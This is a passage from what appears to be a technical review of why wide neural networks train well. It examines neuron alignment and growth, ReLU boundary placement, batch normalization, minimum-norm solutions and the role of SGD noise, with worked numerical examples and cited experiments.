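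Suppose these two neurons together must supply one unit of output along γ, and γ shrinks in proportion to the output still missing. This slows the growth of both neurons equally, so their ratio does not change. Training ends with the first neuron supplying about 94% of the output and the second about 6%.

The training loss does not depend on how a combined output is split among neurons that point the same way. Two such neurons could be merged into one, so one large neuron fits the data no better than two equal ones. Unequal growth can therefore explain why many neurons stay small and why pruning can remove them, but not why the network fits its data.

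### Starting angles and final sizes on CIFAR-10

Pinson tested these ideas on grayscale CIFAR-10 images, with airplanes and cats in one class and cars and birds in the other. She first trained 250 neurons on 200 images from very small starting weights. The starting angle between a neuron's weights and γ largely predicted how strong the neuron became. After training, she merged neurons that pointed in almost exactly the same direction, which left 150 neurons and raised the loss by only 0.1%.

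The angle at step 500, just before the loss fell, predicted final strength even better. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the angle at step 500, unlike the starting angle, partly measures how much the neuron has already grown. While γ is constant, only the part of a neuron's input weights along γ changes, so any neuron that has grown a lot must already point nearly along γ.

When the starting weights had a more usual scale, the neurons aligned less and Pinson could no longer merge them without affecting the loss. The early angles still largely predicted final strength, with both 200 and 2,000 images. Pinson calls the network with 2,000 images underparameterized, but it has about 257,000 parameters, so it is overparameterized in the sense used here. All her CIFAR-10 networks had 250 neurons, so these results do not show how the neurons' relative growth changes with width.

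The growth formula also assumes that the same examples keep activating a neuron. Pinson argues that this is reasonable for groups of aligned neurons shortly before the loss drops, but not afterward, when a neuron may respond to different examples and turn in a new direction. This means a weak neuron can still catch up. Groups also learn at different speeds. On an artificial task with four clusters of points at different distances from the origin, the loss fell in four separate drops. Pruning the small neurons early could therefore remove a group that had not yet begun to grow.

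### Lucky student neurons

In *Luck Matters* (2019), Tian, Jiang and colleagues apply a similar idea to teacher-student experiments. They prove that student neurons that start close enough to teacher neurons converge to them, and that closer ones converge faster. When a two-layer student has more neurons than its teacher, the output weights of the neurons that did not start close to a teacher neuron shrink to zero.

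The proofs assume that different teacher neurons are rarely active on the same inputs. They also assume that every teacher neuron already has a student neuron nearby, so they do not show how wide the student network must be for this to happen by chance.

In simulations, Tian and colleagues trained students with 1 to 50 times as many neurons per hidden layer as their teachers, and measured how closely the best-matching student neuron followed each teacher neuron. Wider students matched their teachers more closely and more consistently, although those 20 and 50 times as wide took longer. In other runs, the student neurons that matched best at the end already ranked high after the first pass through the data.

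These runs used fresh random inputs. When Tian and colleagues switched to a fixed training set, the match soon stopped improving. They suspect that some neurons were active on too few examples to learn from.

### Competing frequencies in modular addition

Frequencies can compete in a similar way within a single neuron. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with 512 hidden neurons trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 23. Each neuron has one input weight for every number from 0 to 22. At the start, these weights are a random mixture of waves with 11 frequencies. After training, nearly all of each neuron's weight is in one frequency.

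He and colleagues analyze this for neurons that square their weighted input. When the starting weights are small, the frequencies in a neuron at first grow separately. Each has a size α in the input weights and β in the output weights, along with a misalignment θ between the phases of the two waves. If p is the number by which the task divides, the sizes grow according to

dα/dt = 2pαβ cos θ and dβ/dt = pα² cos θ

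The misalignment shrinks at the same time. If all the frequencies start at the same size, the one with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate. Otherwise, the starting sizes matter too.

Growth here is faster than exponential, because the rate rises with the square of the size. Suppose two perfectly aligned frequencies start at β = 0.011 and β = 0.010, each with α = √2β. When the first reaches 1, the second has only reached 0.1, so a 10% difference has become tenfold. If both had grown exponentially at the same rate, the difference would still be 10%.

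Such fast growth can also interfere with training. He et al. report that networks of squaring neurons often train unstably because a few neurons with well-aligned phases dominate the output before the others have grown enough. ReLU networks learned the task more reliably.

A network also needs variety across its neurons to solve the task. In constructed networks with 128 neurons each, the loss was 1.64 when all the neurons shared one frequency and practically zero when they covered all 11 frequencies. A wide network is more likely to start with enough variety, but He and colleagues note that training can succeed without a large width.

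### When early alignment leaves a network stuck

Boursier and Flammarion call early alignment a "two-edged sword" because it can simplify a network so much that it no longer fits its data. Their example has three training points, which in one version have inputs −0.9, 0 and 0.9 and targets 1, 0.1 and 1. Two ReLU neurons with biases can fit these points, one sloping up to the left and the other to the right.

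At the start of training, every neuron that has a positive output weight and responds to any of the points turns toward the sum of all three yᵢxᵢ, which is (0, 2.1) with the constant input included. Each of these neurons therefore comes to give nearly the same output at all three points. Neurons with negative output weights shrink because all the targets are positive.

From then on, the network acts as a single linear function on the training data and converges to the least-squares line, which here is flat at 0.7. The errors are −0.3, 0.6 and −0.3, and the loss is 0.27.

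A neuron with a positive output weight could lower the loss if it responded only to the left point, but the remaining positive neurons each respond to all three points or to none. To lower the loss, a neuron with a negative output weight would have to respond more strongly to the middle point than to the outer two on average. No ReLU neuron can do this, because its output is a convex function of the input.

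Boursier and Flammarion prove that training ends at the least-squares line at any width if the starting weights are below a certain scale. They draw each neuron's weights in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the width, and the required scale does not otherwise depend on m. This result is consistent with the global guarantees for infinitely wide networks, because those proofs assume smooth activation functions or unlimited data so that the neurons keep covering all directions.

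The failure also depends on the starting balance between layers. Boursier and Flammarion assume that each neuron's output weight is at least as large as the length of its input weight vector. If the output weights can start smaller, some change sign during alignment, and training then fits the three points exactly. But in a larger example, a network with such a start still failed, ending up equivalent to a network of five neurons when the data required eight. Larger starting weights can prevent such failures, but they also move the network toward the lazy regime.

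### What extra width adds

On the race account, each added neuron starts in another random direction. Adding neurons therefore makes it more likely that each direction the task requires has at least one neuron turning toward it, as in the four-cluster example in the previous section.

*Tilting the Odds at the Lottery* reports that Ben Arous and colleagues (2023) showed that, for a noiseless version of that task, the chance of an optimal solution increases exponentially with width. A network that starts with several neurons on one cluster and none on another does not recover. In the three-point example, by contrast, no neuron keeps the direction the network needs, so extra neurons do not help.

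Adding neurons is much less effective at supplying one that starts very close to a given direction. With 1,024 inputs, the closest of 250 random neurons typically starts about 85° from a given direction, and the closest of 2,500 starts about 84° away. Width therefore helps mainly by making it likely that some neuron will turn toward each useful direction, even from far away.

Neurons develop independently while they are small, but each is only one part of a possible solution, so more starting directions do not amount to more independent attempts at the task. Once the neurons grow, each also changes the error that the others are trained on, which can either prevent a neuron from learning or push it toward something the others have not learned.

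Safran and Shamir's teacher-student experiments suggest that these later interactions matter a lot. If each student neuron learned a randomly chosen teacher neuron, ten students would cover all ten teacher neurons 0.04% of the time, and 11 students would cover them 0.2% of the time. The observed success rates were 65.4% with ten students and 99.9% with 11. Those students had fixed output weights, so the growth equations above do not apply to them directly. Still, if several neurons often start nearest the same teacher neuron, some of them must later move to different ones.

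## More neurons place more boundaries near the data

A ReLU neuron's weights and bias determine where in the input space it switches on or off, and a network can bend its output only at these places. According to the placement explanation, small networks fail because too few of their neurons switch where the output has to bend to fit the data. Large networks have so many neurons that some are likely to switch in the right places.

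### How a ReLU network divides its input space

With one input, a neuron with weight w and bias b switches at x = −b/w, which is its breakpoint. If its output weight is a, the slope of the network's output changes there by a|w|. Between breakpoints, the output is a straight line. A triangular peak at 0.5, for example, needs three breakpoints:

f(x) = max(0, x − 0.3) − 2·max(0, x − 0.5) + max(0, x − 0.7)

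The slope is 0 up to 0.3, then 1, then −1, and 0 again after 0.7. If all the breakpoints were above 0.8, no choice of output weights could produce this peak.

A neuron in the first layer switches between active and inactive where w·x + b = 0, which is a line when there are two inputs and a hyperplane when there are more. These boundaries divide the input space into regions, which together form the network's partition. The same neurons are active throughout a region, so the output there is a single affine function of the inputs (a weighted sum plus a constant).

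Neurons in deeper layers have boundaries that bend. Suppose the first layer computes h₁ = max(0, x₁) and h₂ = max(0, x₂), and a second-layer neuron switches where h₂ = h₁ + 0.5. Where x₁ is negative, this boundary is the horizontal line x₂ = 0.5. Where x₁ is positive, it rises at 45 degrees. Huang (2026) proves in *On the Principles of Deep Feedforward ReLU Networks* that a deeper neuron's boundary can bend where it crosses the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer. These bends make it easier to fit the partition to the shape of the data.

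### Boundaries placed without regard to the data

Standard initialization methods draw the weights at random without using the training data. Steinwart (2019) explains in *A Sober Look at Neural Network Initializations* that the two most common methods set the variance of the weights so that gradients neither explode nor vanish in deep networks. These methods are not designed to place boundaries where the data are.

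The first version of *Max-Affine Spline Insights Into Deep Network Pruning* (2021), by You, Balestriero and colleagues, attributes the need for large networks to this. Its abstract argues that without data-aware initialization, engineers have to overparameterize a network to reach high performance, and can then prune what they don't need. "Performance" could refer to accuracy on new data as well as to training loss. The published version's abstract omits this argument.

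A simple calculation shows how much width could help. Suppose a network has one input between 0 and 1, and each neuron's breakpoint is fixed at a random position in that range. The target function bends in four places, and a good fit needs at least one breakpoint in each of four separate windows of length 0.1.

Four neurons succeed only if their breakpoints land in four different windows, which happens with probability 4! × 0.1⁴, or 0.24%. With 40 neurons, a given window stays empty with probability 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.5%, and all four windows contain a breakpoint about 94% of the time. The target has only four bends, so most of the 40 neurons are unnecessary after training.

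With more than one input variable, a boundary must also have a suitable orientation, and random neurons rarely start close to a given direction when there are many input variables. This explanation is therefore more plausible when there are few input variables or when training can turn boundaries a long way.

### One data point in each piece

Sahs, Pyle and colleagues (2020) made this argument earlier and more fully in *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines*, for networks with one input and one hidden layer. They call a partition "lonely" if no piece contains more than one training point. They suggest that overparameterization may help because it makes a lonely partition more likely, both at the start and later in training.

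Their argument uses a theorem about points where the gradient is zero. If at least one neuron responds to all the data, each straight piece of the output at such a point is the least-squares fit to the training points in that piece. A line fitted to three or more points can miss some of them, so training can stop with a positive loss. When the partition is lonely, each piece contains at most one training point and the fit passes through it, so training cannot stop at a positive loss.

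This is closely related to the kernel argument for wide networks. Suppose three evenly spaced training points lie in the same linear piece. A small change to the weights changes the three outputs by amounts that lie on a straight line. Errors in the pattern (1, −2, 1) are at right angles to every such change, so gradient descent cannot reduce them unless a breakpoint first moves in among the points. The pattern is an eigenvector of the neural tangent kernel with eigenvalue zero. Adding breakpoints between the points lets gradient descent reduce these errors.

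Sahs and colleagues estimate that the width has to grow as the square of the number of training points to make a lonely partition likely at the start of training. (Their printed formula has this probability falling as width grows, apparently by mistake.) The calculation is the same as in the birthday problem. If ten training points fall at random among 100 equal pieces, they all land in different pieces 63% of the time, and with 1,000 pieces this rises to 96%.

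Sahs and colleagues also found that the share of training points alone in their piece rose with the ratio of neurons to training points. This confirms the geometric claim but does not show that training succeeds because points are alone in their pieces.

The condition is also less informative for images, because training points with many inputs are easy to separate. If 4,000 images were all 60 degrees apart, 50 random boundaries through the origin would put every image in its own region about 99% of the time. So even a narrow network can start with one image per region. But the 4,000 regions share the parameters of 50 neurons, so the network cannot adjust the output in each region independently, which makes fitting the images harder than separating them.

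### How far training moves the boundaries

If neurons could move their breakpoints anywhere, four neurons would be enough for the four windows. The benefit of extra neurons therefore depends on how far breakpoints can travel. Suppose each can move up to 0.05 in either direction, and the windows are at least 0.1 apart and 0.05 from the ends of the range. In the best case, where some neuron always moves into any window within reach, the chances of success become:

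| Neurons | Breakpoints fixed | Breakpoints can move 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.24% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 14% | 61% |
| 20 | 58% | 95% |
| 40 | 94% | 99.9% |

Even this small amount of movement halves the width needed for a success rate of about 95%.

In the journal version of their paper, Sahs, Pyle and colleagues (2022) show that a breakpoint's speed during training depends on the balance between the layers' weights. Multiplying a neuron's input weight and bias by α and dividing its output weight by α doesn't change what the neuron computes. But its breakpoint then initially moves 1/α² times as fast, and the slope change at the breakpoint adjusts about α² times as fast. With α = 2, for example, the breakpoint initially moves a quarter as fast.

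If α is very large, the breakpoints stay fixed and training only adjusts the slopes. This is the lazy regime, where the first column of the table applies. If α is small, breakpoints move toward nearby places where the network does not yet bend enough, and often cluster there.

Such movement can also make a good initial partition worse. In Boursier and Flammarion's three-point example, early alignment leaves every active neuron responding to all three points, so no breakpoint lies between them, no matter how wide the network is.

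In experiments at standard settings, Sahs and colleagues found that breakpoints could not move very far from where they started, so networks fit poorly even when they had plenty of breakpoints. Standard initialization also concentrates breakpoints near zero. If weights and biases are normally distributed with equal spread, 25% of the breakpoints start between 0 and 1 but only 2.4% between 3 and 4. *On the Effective Number of Linear Regions in Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (2022) proves that breakpoints hardly move, but only under its own assumptions.

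The journal version also compares gradient descent with a method that searches directly for the best piecewise linear fit. For a quadratic target, the direct search brought the training error close to zero with about 100 pieces, while networks trained by several kinds of gradient descent needed orders of magnitude more for similar results. Either poor breakpoint placement or slow convergence of the slopes could explain this gap, and the comparison does not separate the two.

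### Partitions in larger networks

Following every boundary is impractical when a network has many inputs, so You et al. track the training examples instead. They give each example a binary code that records which neurons are active on it. The partition distance between two moments in training is the fraction of code entries that differ, averaged over the examples. An example whose code changes from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 1, 1) contributes 1/3 to this average, because one of its three entries has changed.

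They measured this distance over 160 epochs (passes through the training data) for AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and for two deeper networks on CIFAR-100, a similar set of images in 100 classes. The distance between consecutive epochs fell below 0.15 within the first few epochs. You and colleagues take this as a signal that they can prune the network and continue training the smaller one. Subnetworks found this early in training are called early-bird tickets.

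The result shows that much of the rearrangement happens early. It does not show that boundaries barely move, because the codes change rapidly at first and a threshold of 0.15 still allows up to 15% of the entries to change from one epoch to the next. The early change in the partition also does not show that the network started with too few good boundaries.

Several visualizations show that the partitions of trained networks follow the task. Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023) developed *SplineCam*, a method that computes the exact partition on a two-dimensional slice of the input space. It starts with the first layer's boundaries, then finds each deeper layer's boundaries region by region.

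They trained two identical networks, each with six layers of 256 neurons, to output the distance from any point to the edge of a shape. The network trained on the shape with the more complicated edge ended up with many more regions. In a three-dimensional version, the boundaries of many neurons ended up close to the surface of the shape. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) plots the regions at successive stages of training on two interlocking half-moons. The regions become more structured as the decision boundary, the line that separates the network's two answers, takes on the shape of the moons.

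However, Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, found that the distance from inputs to the nearest boundary first increased during training and then decreased. They measured this distance for 10,000 randomly selected inputs. They suggest that networks first learn simple patterns, which requires few boundaries near the data, and then refine the fit to individual examples.

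The number of regions is a poor guide to whether a network can fit its data. In principle, it can grow exponentially with depth, but a companion paper by Hanin and Rolnick finds that real ReLU networks have surprisingly few activation patterns, the combinations of active neurons that define regions. *Expressivity Saturation* concludes that the regions must also be arranged to support a suitable decision boundary, so having many of them is not enough.

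A failing network can even end with fewer regions than a successful one. *The Evolution of the Interplay Between Input Distributions and Linear Regions* (2023) reports on networks with three hidden layers of 32 neurons, trained for 50,000 epochs on random data. The number of regions first grew with the number of examples. At 2,000 examples, accuracy dropped and the number of regions fell sharply. At 10,000 examples, the number of regions was close to its lowest.

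If the placement account is right, training should fail when a task needs more boundaries than the network can place. But there are only 2,112 weights and biases between these hidden layers, so the network may have failed because it had too few parameters. The loss of regions could also be a result of failed training rather than its cause.

### Unneeded boundaries

If a wide network succeeds because a few of its boundaries are well placed, most of the others should be removable after training. You et al. tested this on a toy classification task with a network of two layers of 20 neurons. They could remove most of the neurons (up to 95% according to the main text, or 80% according to a figure caption) as long as the remaining boundaries preserved the shape of the decision boundary.

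They then developed a pruning method for larger networks that looks for pairs of neurons with similar weight directions and biases. Such neurons have similar boundaries, so removing one should change the partition little. The cost in test accuracy after retraining depends on the network and the task:

| Network and data | Channels removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreResNet-101, CIFAR-10 | 70% | 93.7% | 91.3% |
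| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 50% | 71.4% | 70.0% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 70% | 71.4% | 64.0% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 50% | 76.0% | 73.4% |

A channel is a group of neurons that apply the same weights at different places in an image. You et al. call a network overparameterized if some of its parts can be removed without hurting performance, whether or not it fits the training data.

These results fit the placement account, but the experiments, like the lottery-ticket ones, start from a large network that has already trained successfully. So they do not show that a small network fails because it lacks well-placed boundaries.

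### Batch normalization as boundary placement

Batch normalization, a standard component of deep networks, can move boundaries closer to the data without making the network wider. For each neuron, it takes the weighted input w·z, where z is the input to the neuron's layer, subtracts its mean over a small batch of examples, and divides by its standard deviation. Researchers usually attribute its benefits to its effect on gradients and the loss surface. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2022) argue in *Batch Normalization Explained* that it also improves the partition.

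If μ is the number subtracted, the neuron's boundary lies where w·z = μ. The distance from an input z to this boundary is |w·z − μ|/‖w‖, so the average squared distance is the average of (w·z − μ)² divided by ‖w‖². This is smallest when μ is the mean of w·z, which is what batch normalization subtracts. So for given weights, batch normalization puts each boundary as close as possible to the layer's inputs in average squared distance, as Balestriero and Baraniuk's theorem states.

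They confirmed the effect in a small residual network with random weights. With batch normalization, more boundaries passed close to CIFAR-10 images than with zero or random biases. The boundaries did not concentrate around images of random noise with the same mean and variance.

A boundary can be close to the data on average but away from where the target bends. Batch normalization includes learned shifts, and before training changes them, all the boundaries of a layer pass through the mean of the layer's inputs. With one input, every first-layer breakpoint would be at the same point, so at most one window in the four-window example would contain a breakpoint, however many neurons the network had. With more inputs, the boundaries still share a point but have different orientations.

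Balestriero and Baraniuk also tested whether this placement helps training. They calculated the means and standard deviations over the whole training set and kept them fixed while SGD trained the weights. On ImageNet, residual networks that started this way learned faster and reached higher accuracy than those with ordinary random weights. Results on CIFAR-100 were similar.

They attribute the gain to the better initial partition. But their initialization also divided by the standard deviations, which keeps signals at a moderate size from layer to layer and so can improve the gradients. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the gain came from the partition.

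In Safran and Shamir's teacher-student problem, every neuron's boundary passes through the center of the data from the start, because the neurons have no biases and the inputs are spread evenly in all directions around zero. Small students therefore can't be failing because their boundaries are too far from the data. Their boundaries may have the wrong orientations, but one or two extra random boundaries in 18 dimensions are very unlikely to supply the right ones. The placement account would also have to explain how extra neurons help the other neurons' boundaries turn.

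### Would better placement reduce the width needed?

If small networks fail because their boundaries start in the wrong places, as the placement account holds, then using the training data to place the initial boundaries should let narrower networks fit the same data. One simple method is to draw a neuron's weights w as usual, choose a random training example x*, and set the bias to −w·x* so that the neuron's boundary passes through x*.

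A proper test would find the smallest width at which networks regularly reach near-zero training loss, under standard initialization and under two alternatives. The first alternative would move the boundaries but keep the sizes of signals and gradients the same. The second would improve those sizes but leave the boundaries where they were. If the placement account is right, the first alternative should reduce the required width even if the second does not.

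Batch normalization would make this comparison fairly easy in a network with one hidden layer, because subtracting the mean moves a neuron's boundary and dividing by the standard deviation does not. The two effects are harder to separate in deeper networks, where the scale of one layer also changes how the boundaries of later layers bend.

Sahs and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to isolating placement. They trained networks with 21 neurons on a sine curve and on a quadratic, with training points only 0.01 apart between −2 and 2. In half the networks, they spaced the breakpoints evenly over this range but kept the starting function nearly the same. These are the mean test losses and standard deviations over five runs:

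| Initialization | Sine | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.10 ± 2.25 | 0.103 ± 0.040 |
| Evenly spaced breakpoints | 2.28 ± 0.46 | 0.112 ± 0.025 |

With training points this dense, the test loss should be close to the training loss. Sahs and colleagues conclude that the density of breakpoints causes the poor fits to the sine curve. The result supports this, but five runs are few when the losses vary so much. Moving the breakpoints may also have changed the sizes of the weights, and therefore the gradients. Because all the networks had 21 neurons, the experiment does not show whether better placement can replace extra width.

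They report a more direct result for training loss on a very small task with α = 100, where breakpoints hardly move. Training loss came close to zero when the breakpoints started evenly spaced, with every training point alone in its piece, but not with standard initialization. This supports the account in a nearly lazy network, but networks whose breakpoints move more might depend less on where they start.

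*Data Topology-Dependent Upper Bounds of Neural Network Widths* (2023) provides evidence that small networks can train well from a suitable start. The paper constructs small networks by hand to separate classes of data with known shapes, then tests whether gradient descent can find them. On two data sets, networks with hand-chosen starting weights and biases converged to the constructed solutions, with first-layer boundaries that enclosed the classes. But choosing these starting values required knowing the solution, not just the locations of the training points, so the result doesn't show that using those locations to place the boundaries would be enough.

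None of these experiments both varies the width and separates the effect of boundary placement from that of scaling. Extra width can also improve scaling. *The Benefits of Over-parameterization at Initialization in Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) bounds the chance that a random ReLU layer distorts the length of its input. The chance that the squared length grows by more than 50% is at most about 16% at width 100 and 0.01% at width 500. A wide network may therefore train more easily because its signals keep their size from layer to layer, even if its boundaries are no better placed.

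## Implicit regularization and the noise of stochastic gradient descent

An overparameterized network usually has infinitely many zero-loss solutions. Implicit regularization is a training method's preference for some of these solutions over others. Researchers mostly use it to explain why large networks do well on new data. It could also help explain why training succeeds, if extra parameters bring the preferred solutions closer or change how the noise of SGD affects training.

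### The smallest exact fit

Gradient descent already shows such a preference in a linear model, which outputs x·θ for an input x and parameters θ. Suppose the model has more parameters than training examples and the training inputs are linearly independent, so infinitely many choices of θ fit the data exactly. With errors rᵢ = xᵢ·θ − yᵢ, the gradient of the loss ½ Σ rᵢ² is Σ rᵢxᵢ. Every step is therefore a weighted sum of the training inputs, and so is the total movement from the starting point θ₀ to the final point θ*.

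Let θ′ be any other exact fit. Since θ′ and θ* give the same output on every example, xᵢ·(θ′ − θ*) = 0 for every i. The difference between the two fits is at right angles to all the inputs, and so to the movement θ* − θ₀ as well. By Pythagoras's theorem,

‖θ′ − θ₀‖² = ‖θ* − θ₀‖² + ‖θ′ − θ*‖²

This means no exact fit lies closer to the starting point than θ*. If training starts from zero, θ* is the exact fit with the smallest norm.

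The smallest case is one equation in two unknowns, such as w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, where the input is (1, 2) and the target is 5. At (0, 0) the error is −5 and the gradient is (−5, −10), so one step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weights to (0.5, 1), where the error is −2.5. Each further step halves the error, and the weights approach (1, 2), which has norm 2.24. The points (3, 1) and (5, 0) also satisfy the equation but have larger norms, 3.16 and 5. From (3, 0), gradient descent instead approaches (3.4, 0.8), the solution nearest to that starting point.

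None of this explains why the loss reaches zero. In this example it does because the model is linear and the equation has a solution, and a method that ended at (5, 0) would also reach zero loss. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018), in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*, point out that earlier work on implicit regularization in least-squares regression assumed that gradient descent reaches an exact fit. A bias toward certain solutions can help explain successful training only if it also makes a solution easier to reach.

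### How far training has to go

Extra parameters can bring the nearest exact fit closer to the starting point. If w₁ were the only weight in the equation above, training would have to move it from 0 to 5. Adding w₂ reduces the distance to 2.24, and a third weight with coefficient 2 would reduce it to 1.67. In a linear model, the squared distance to the nearest exact fit is r₀ᵀK⁻¹r₀, where r₀ is the list of starting errors and K is the neural tangent kernel. A new parameter that starts at zero leaves r₀ unchanged and does not lower rᵀKr for any r, so it cannot increase the distance.

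A nonlinear model is also more likely to stay well behaved if training moves its parameters only a short distance. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition already limits this distance. If the eigenvalues of K stay at or above a positive number λ_min around the starting point, gradient flow ends at most ‖r₀‖/√λ_min from that point.

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi prove that if the eigenvalues also stay at or below λ_max, no exact fit in that region can be closer to the initial weights than ‖r₀‖/√λ_max. Training therefore ends at most √(λ_max/λ_min) times as far from the initial weights as the nearest solution. For a kernel with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5, that factor is about 1.7.

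This theorem depends on the same property of K as the guarantees for very wide networks, so it refines the near-linear explanation more than it competes with it. The effect of width on how far the weights move also depends on how the network scales its output. With the √m scaling of very wide networks, the total distance stays about the same as width grows, but the norm of the full initial weight vector increases, so the relative movement shrinks.

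Oymak and Soltanolkotabi varied the number of examples rather than the number of parameters. They trained a small convolutional network on 500 or 5,000 MNIST digits, repeating each run 20 times. By the time the error had fallen to 20% of its starting value, the output layer had moved by 25% of its starting norm with 500 examples and by 50% with 5,000. The layer moved farther when there were more examples per parameter, as the theory predicts. The experiment does not show that widening the network would shorten this distance, and they trained with Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts its step sizes.

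Their theorem for two-layer networks doesn't explain the effect of width either, since it holds for any number of hidden neurons. But it does require at least as many input dimensions as training examples and an activation function that always slopes upward, which excludes the ReLU.

They get closer to practical sizes with a simpler nonlinear model, which learns a d × d matrix as the product of a d × r matrix and its transpose. With random inputs, arbitrary labels and starting weights of a suitable size, gradient descent provably fits N examples once the number of parameters, dr, exceeds N by a constant factor. Earlier guarantees typically required r to be at least √N. For 10,000 examples and d = 1,000, r would have to be at least 100 under the earlier guarantees, but some constant times 10 under this one.

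For ReLU networks, training only the output weights has a better guarantee than many proofs give for training the hidden weights. *Overparameterized Nonlinear Optimization with Applications to Neural Nets* (Oymak) shows that if the hidden weights are random and fixed, slightly more neurons than examples are enough for an exact fit. The network is then linear in the trained weights, so the least-squares argument applies exactly, and gradient descent started from zero finds the smallest output weights that fit the data.

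Oymak's best bound for training the hidden weights of a ReLU network requires a width of about N⁴/d³, where N is the number of examples and d is the number of inputs. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 1,000 examples with 100 inputs each would require a million neurons, compared with about 1,000 when training only the output weights. Counting parameters suggests that about ten trained hidden neurons could be enough, and Oymak notes that experiments support this count. Neither the minimum-norm argument nor the distance bound explains why training succeeds with so few neurons.

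### Faster training through redundant layers

Extra parameters can also speed up training without changing what a model can represent. Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018), in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*, show this by replacing the weight vector w of a linear model with the product uv of a number u and a vector v. The model remains linear, but gradient descent on u and v takes a different path. If |u| = ‖v‖ at the start, gradient flow changes the product w = uv according to

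dw/dt = −‖w‖(g + g_w)

where g is the gradient in the original model and g_w is the part of g that points along w. The effective step size grows with the length of w. The extra term speeds up movement along w, which, after a start near zero, is a weighted sum of past gradients. Arora and colleagues compare the combined effect to momentum and adaptive step sizes, two standard ways of accelerating gradient descent.

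This can help when the loss surface is steep at first and flat later. For example, if the loss per data point is ¼r⁴, its curvature is 3r², which falls by a factor of 100 as the error r shrinks from 10 to 1. *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (2024) explains that a step size small enough to prevent divergence at the start makes progress slow once the surface has flattened. In the product form, the early steps are small because w starts near zero, and they become larger as w grows.

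In some experiments, Arora and colleagues found that redundant layers made gradient descent faster than AdaGrad and AdaDelta, which adapt the step size. They also sped up the training of a nonlinear network by replacing its hidden layers with pairs of linear ones. They proved that no penalty added to the loss can reproduce the effect.

However, this result is about depth, since Arora and colleagues note that wide and narrow redundant layers have the same effect. In regression, they found acceleration only for losses that raise the error to a power above two. For squared error, Saxe and colleagues had concluded in 2013 that extra depth can modestly slow training. The linear problems in the theory have no bad minima, so gradient descent would solve them without the redundant layers. Acceleration may explain why some larger networks need fewer steps, but not why narrow networks get stuck.

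### Why an exact fit removes the noise

At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients on individual examples average to zero, but most are not zero, so SGD with a constant step size keeps moving. The usual remedy is to reduce the step size over time, which slows convergence.

Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and two training examples, one requiring w = 1 and the other w = −1. No value fits both, and the loss is lowest at w = 0. An SGD step of size 0.1 moves w a tenth of the way toward 1 or −1, depending on the example it draws. Even from w = 0, the next step moves w to 0.1 or −0.1. In the long run, w fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of 0.23.

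This changes if we add a second unknown, b, and the examples require a + b = 1 and a − b = −1. Setting b to zero gives the first problem again, but a = 0 and b = 1 fit both examples. A step of size 0.1 on either equation reduces its error by 20% and leaves the other error unchanged. The expected loss falls by 18% per step, and after 40 steps it is less than a thousandth of its starting value. The noise disappears too, because each example's gradient shrinks to zero with its error.

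In *The Power of Interpolation*, Ma, Bassily and Belkin (2017) connect this effect to overparameterized learning. They assume that each example's loss is convex and smooth and that some solution fits every example. If the average loss is also strongly convex (curved upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction), SGD with a constant step size converges exponentially.

A linear model with more parameters than examples does not meet the last condition, because its loss is flat in some directions. For squared error, Ma and colleagues prove that SGD never moves in the flat directions and still converges exponentially in the others.

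Their analysis also explains why small batches are efficient. Up to a critical batch size, doubling the batch roughly halves the number of steps. Beyond that size, enlarging the batch further can reduce the number of steps by at most a factor of about four. For squared error, the critical size is about β/λ + 1, where β is the largest squared length of an input and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ.

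If β is 1 and λ is 0.1, the critical batch size is about 11 examples. With 10,000 training examples, a full-gradient step then takes about 900 times as much computation as an SGD step with that batch size, but using full gradients reduces the number of steps by at most a factor of four. Ma and colleagues found the predicted pattern when they trained kernel methods, which are linear in their parameters, on 10,000 examples of digits and speech.

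Interpolation therefore explains how SGD can fit a large data set quickly once it can reach a suitable solution. It doesn't explain as well why small networks fail. In the problem with one unknown, no exact fit exists, so the loss would stay positive even under full gradient descent, which has no sampling noise and would settle at w = 0.

When a small network has an exact solution, the gradient noise vanishes there, as it does in a large network. In Safran and Shamir's experiments, student networks as wide as their teachers often failed to reach such a solution, even though training used the exact gradient, which has no sampling noise.

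### Training without sampling noise

Noise could also help training by pushing a network out of bad minima or away from saddle points. *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) reviews the theory behind this idea. Gradient descent without noise also avoids saddle points under suitable conditions, but they can slow it down much more than they slow a method with random perturbations.

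They then tested whether a standard image classifier needs the noise. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10, first with batches of 128 images and then with the full gradient over all 50,000:

| Training method | Passes through the data | Steps | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 300 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full gradient, same settings | 300 | 300 | 75.42% |
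| Full gradient, longer training and gentler schedule | 3,000 | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same with a gradient penalty and larger steps | 3,000 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

With the original settings, full-gradient training took 1/390 as many steps as SGD. It worked poorly and was unstable, with sudden spikes in the loss. Gradient clipping, which limits the length of each step by shortening the gradient when it is too long, reduced the effects of this instability and brought the training loss close to that of SGD.

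Training could therefore reach a low loss without the gradient penalty in the last row, which mainly improved accuracy on new images. SGD with large steps behaves approximately as if the loss contained a small extra term proportional to the average squared length of the batch gradients. Geiping and colleagues added this term explicitly, as a penalty that can be switched on or off.

Adding noise to the full gradient was not enough to fix the original run. One kind of noise raised accuracy from 75.42% to 79.25%, and another lowered it to 61.41%. This suggests that the run did poorly mainly because it took too few steps and its steps were unstable.

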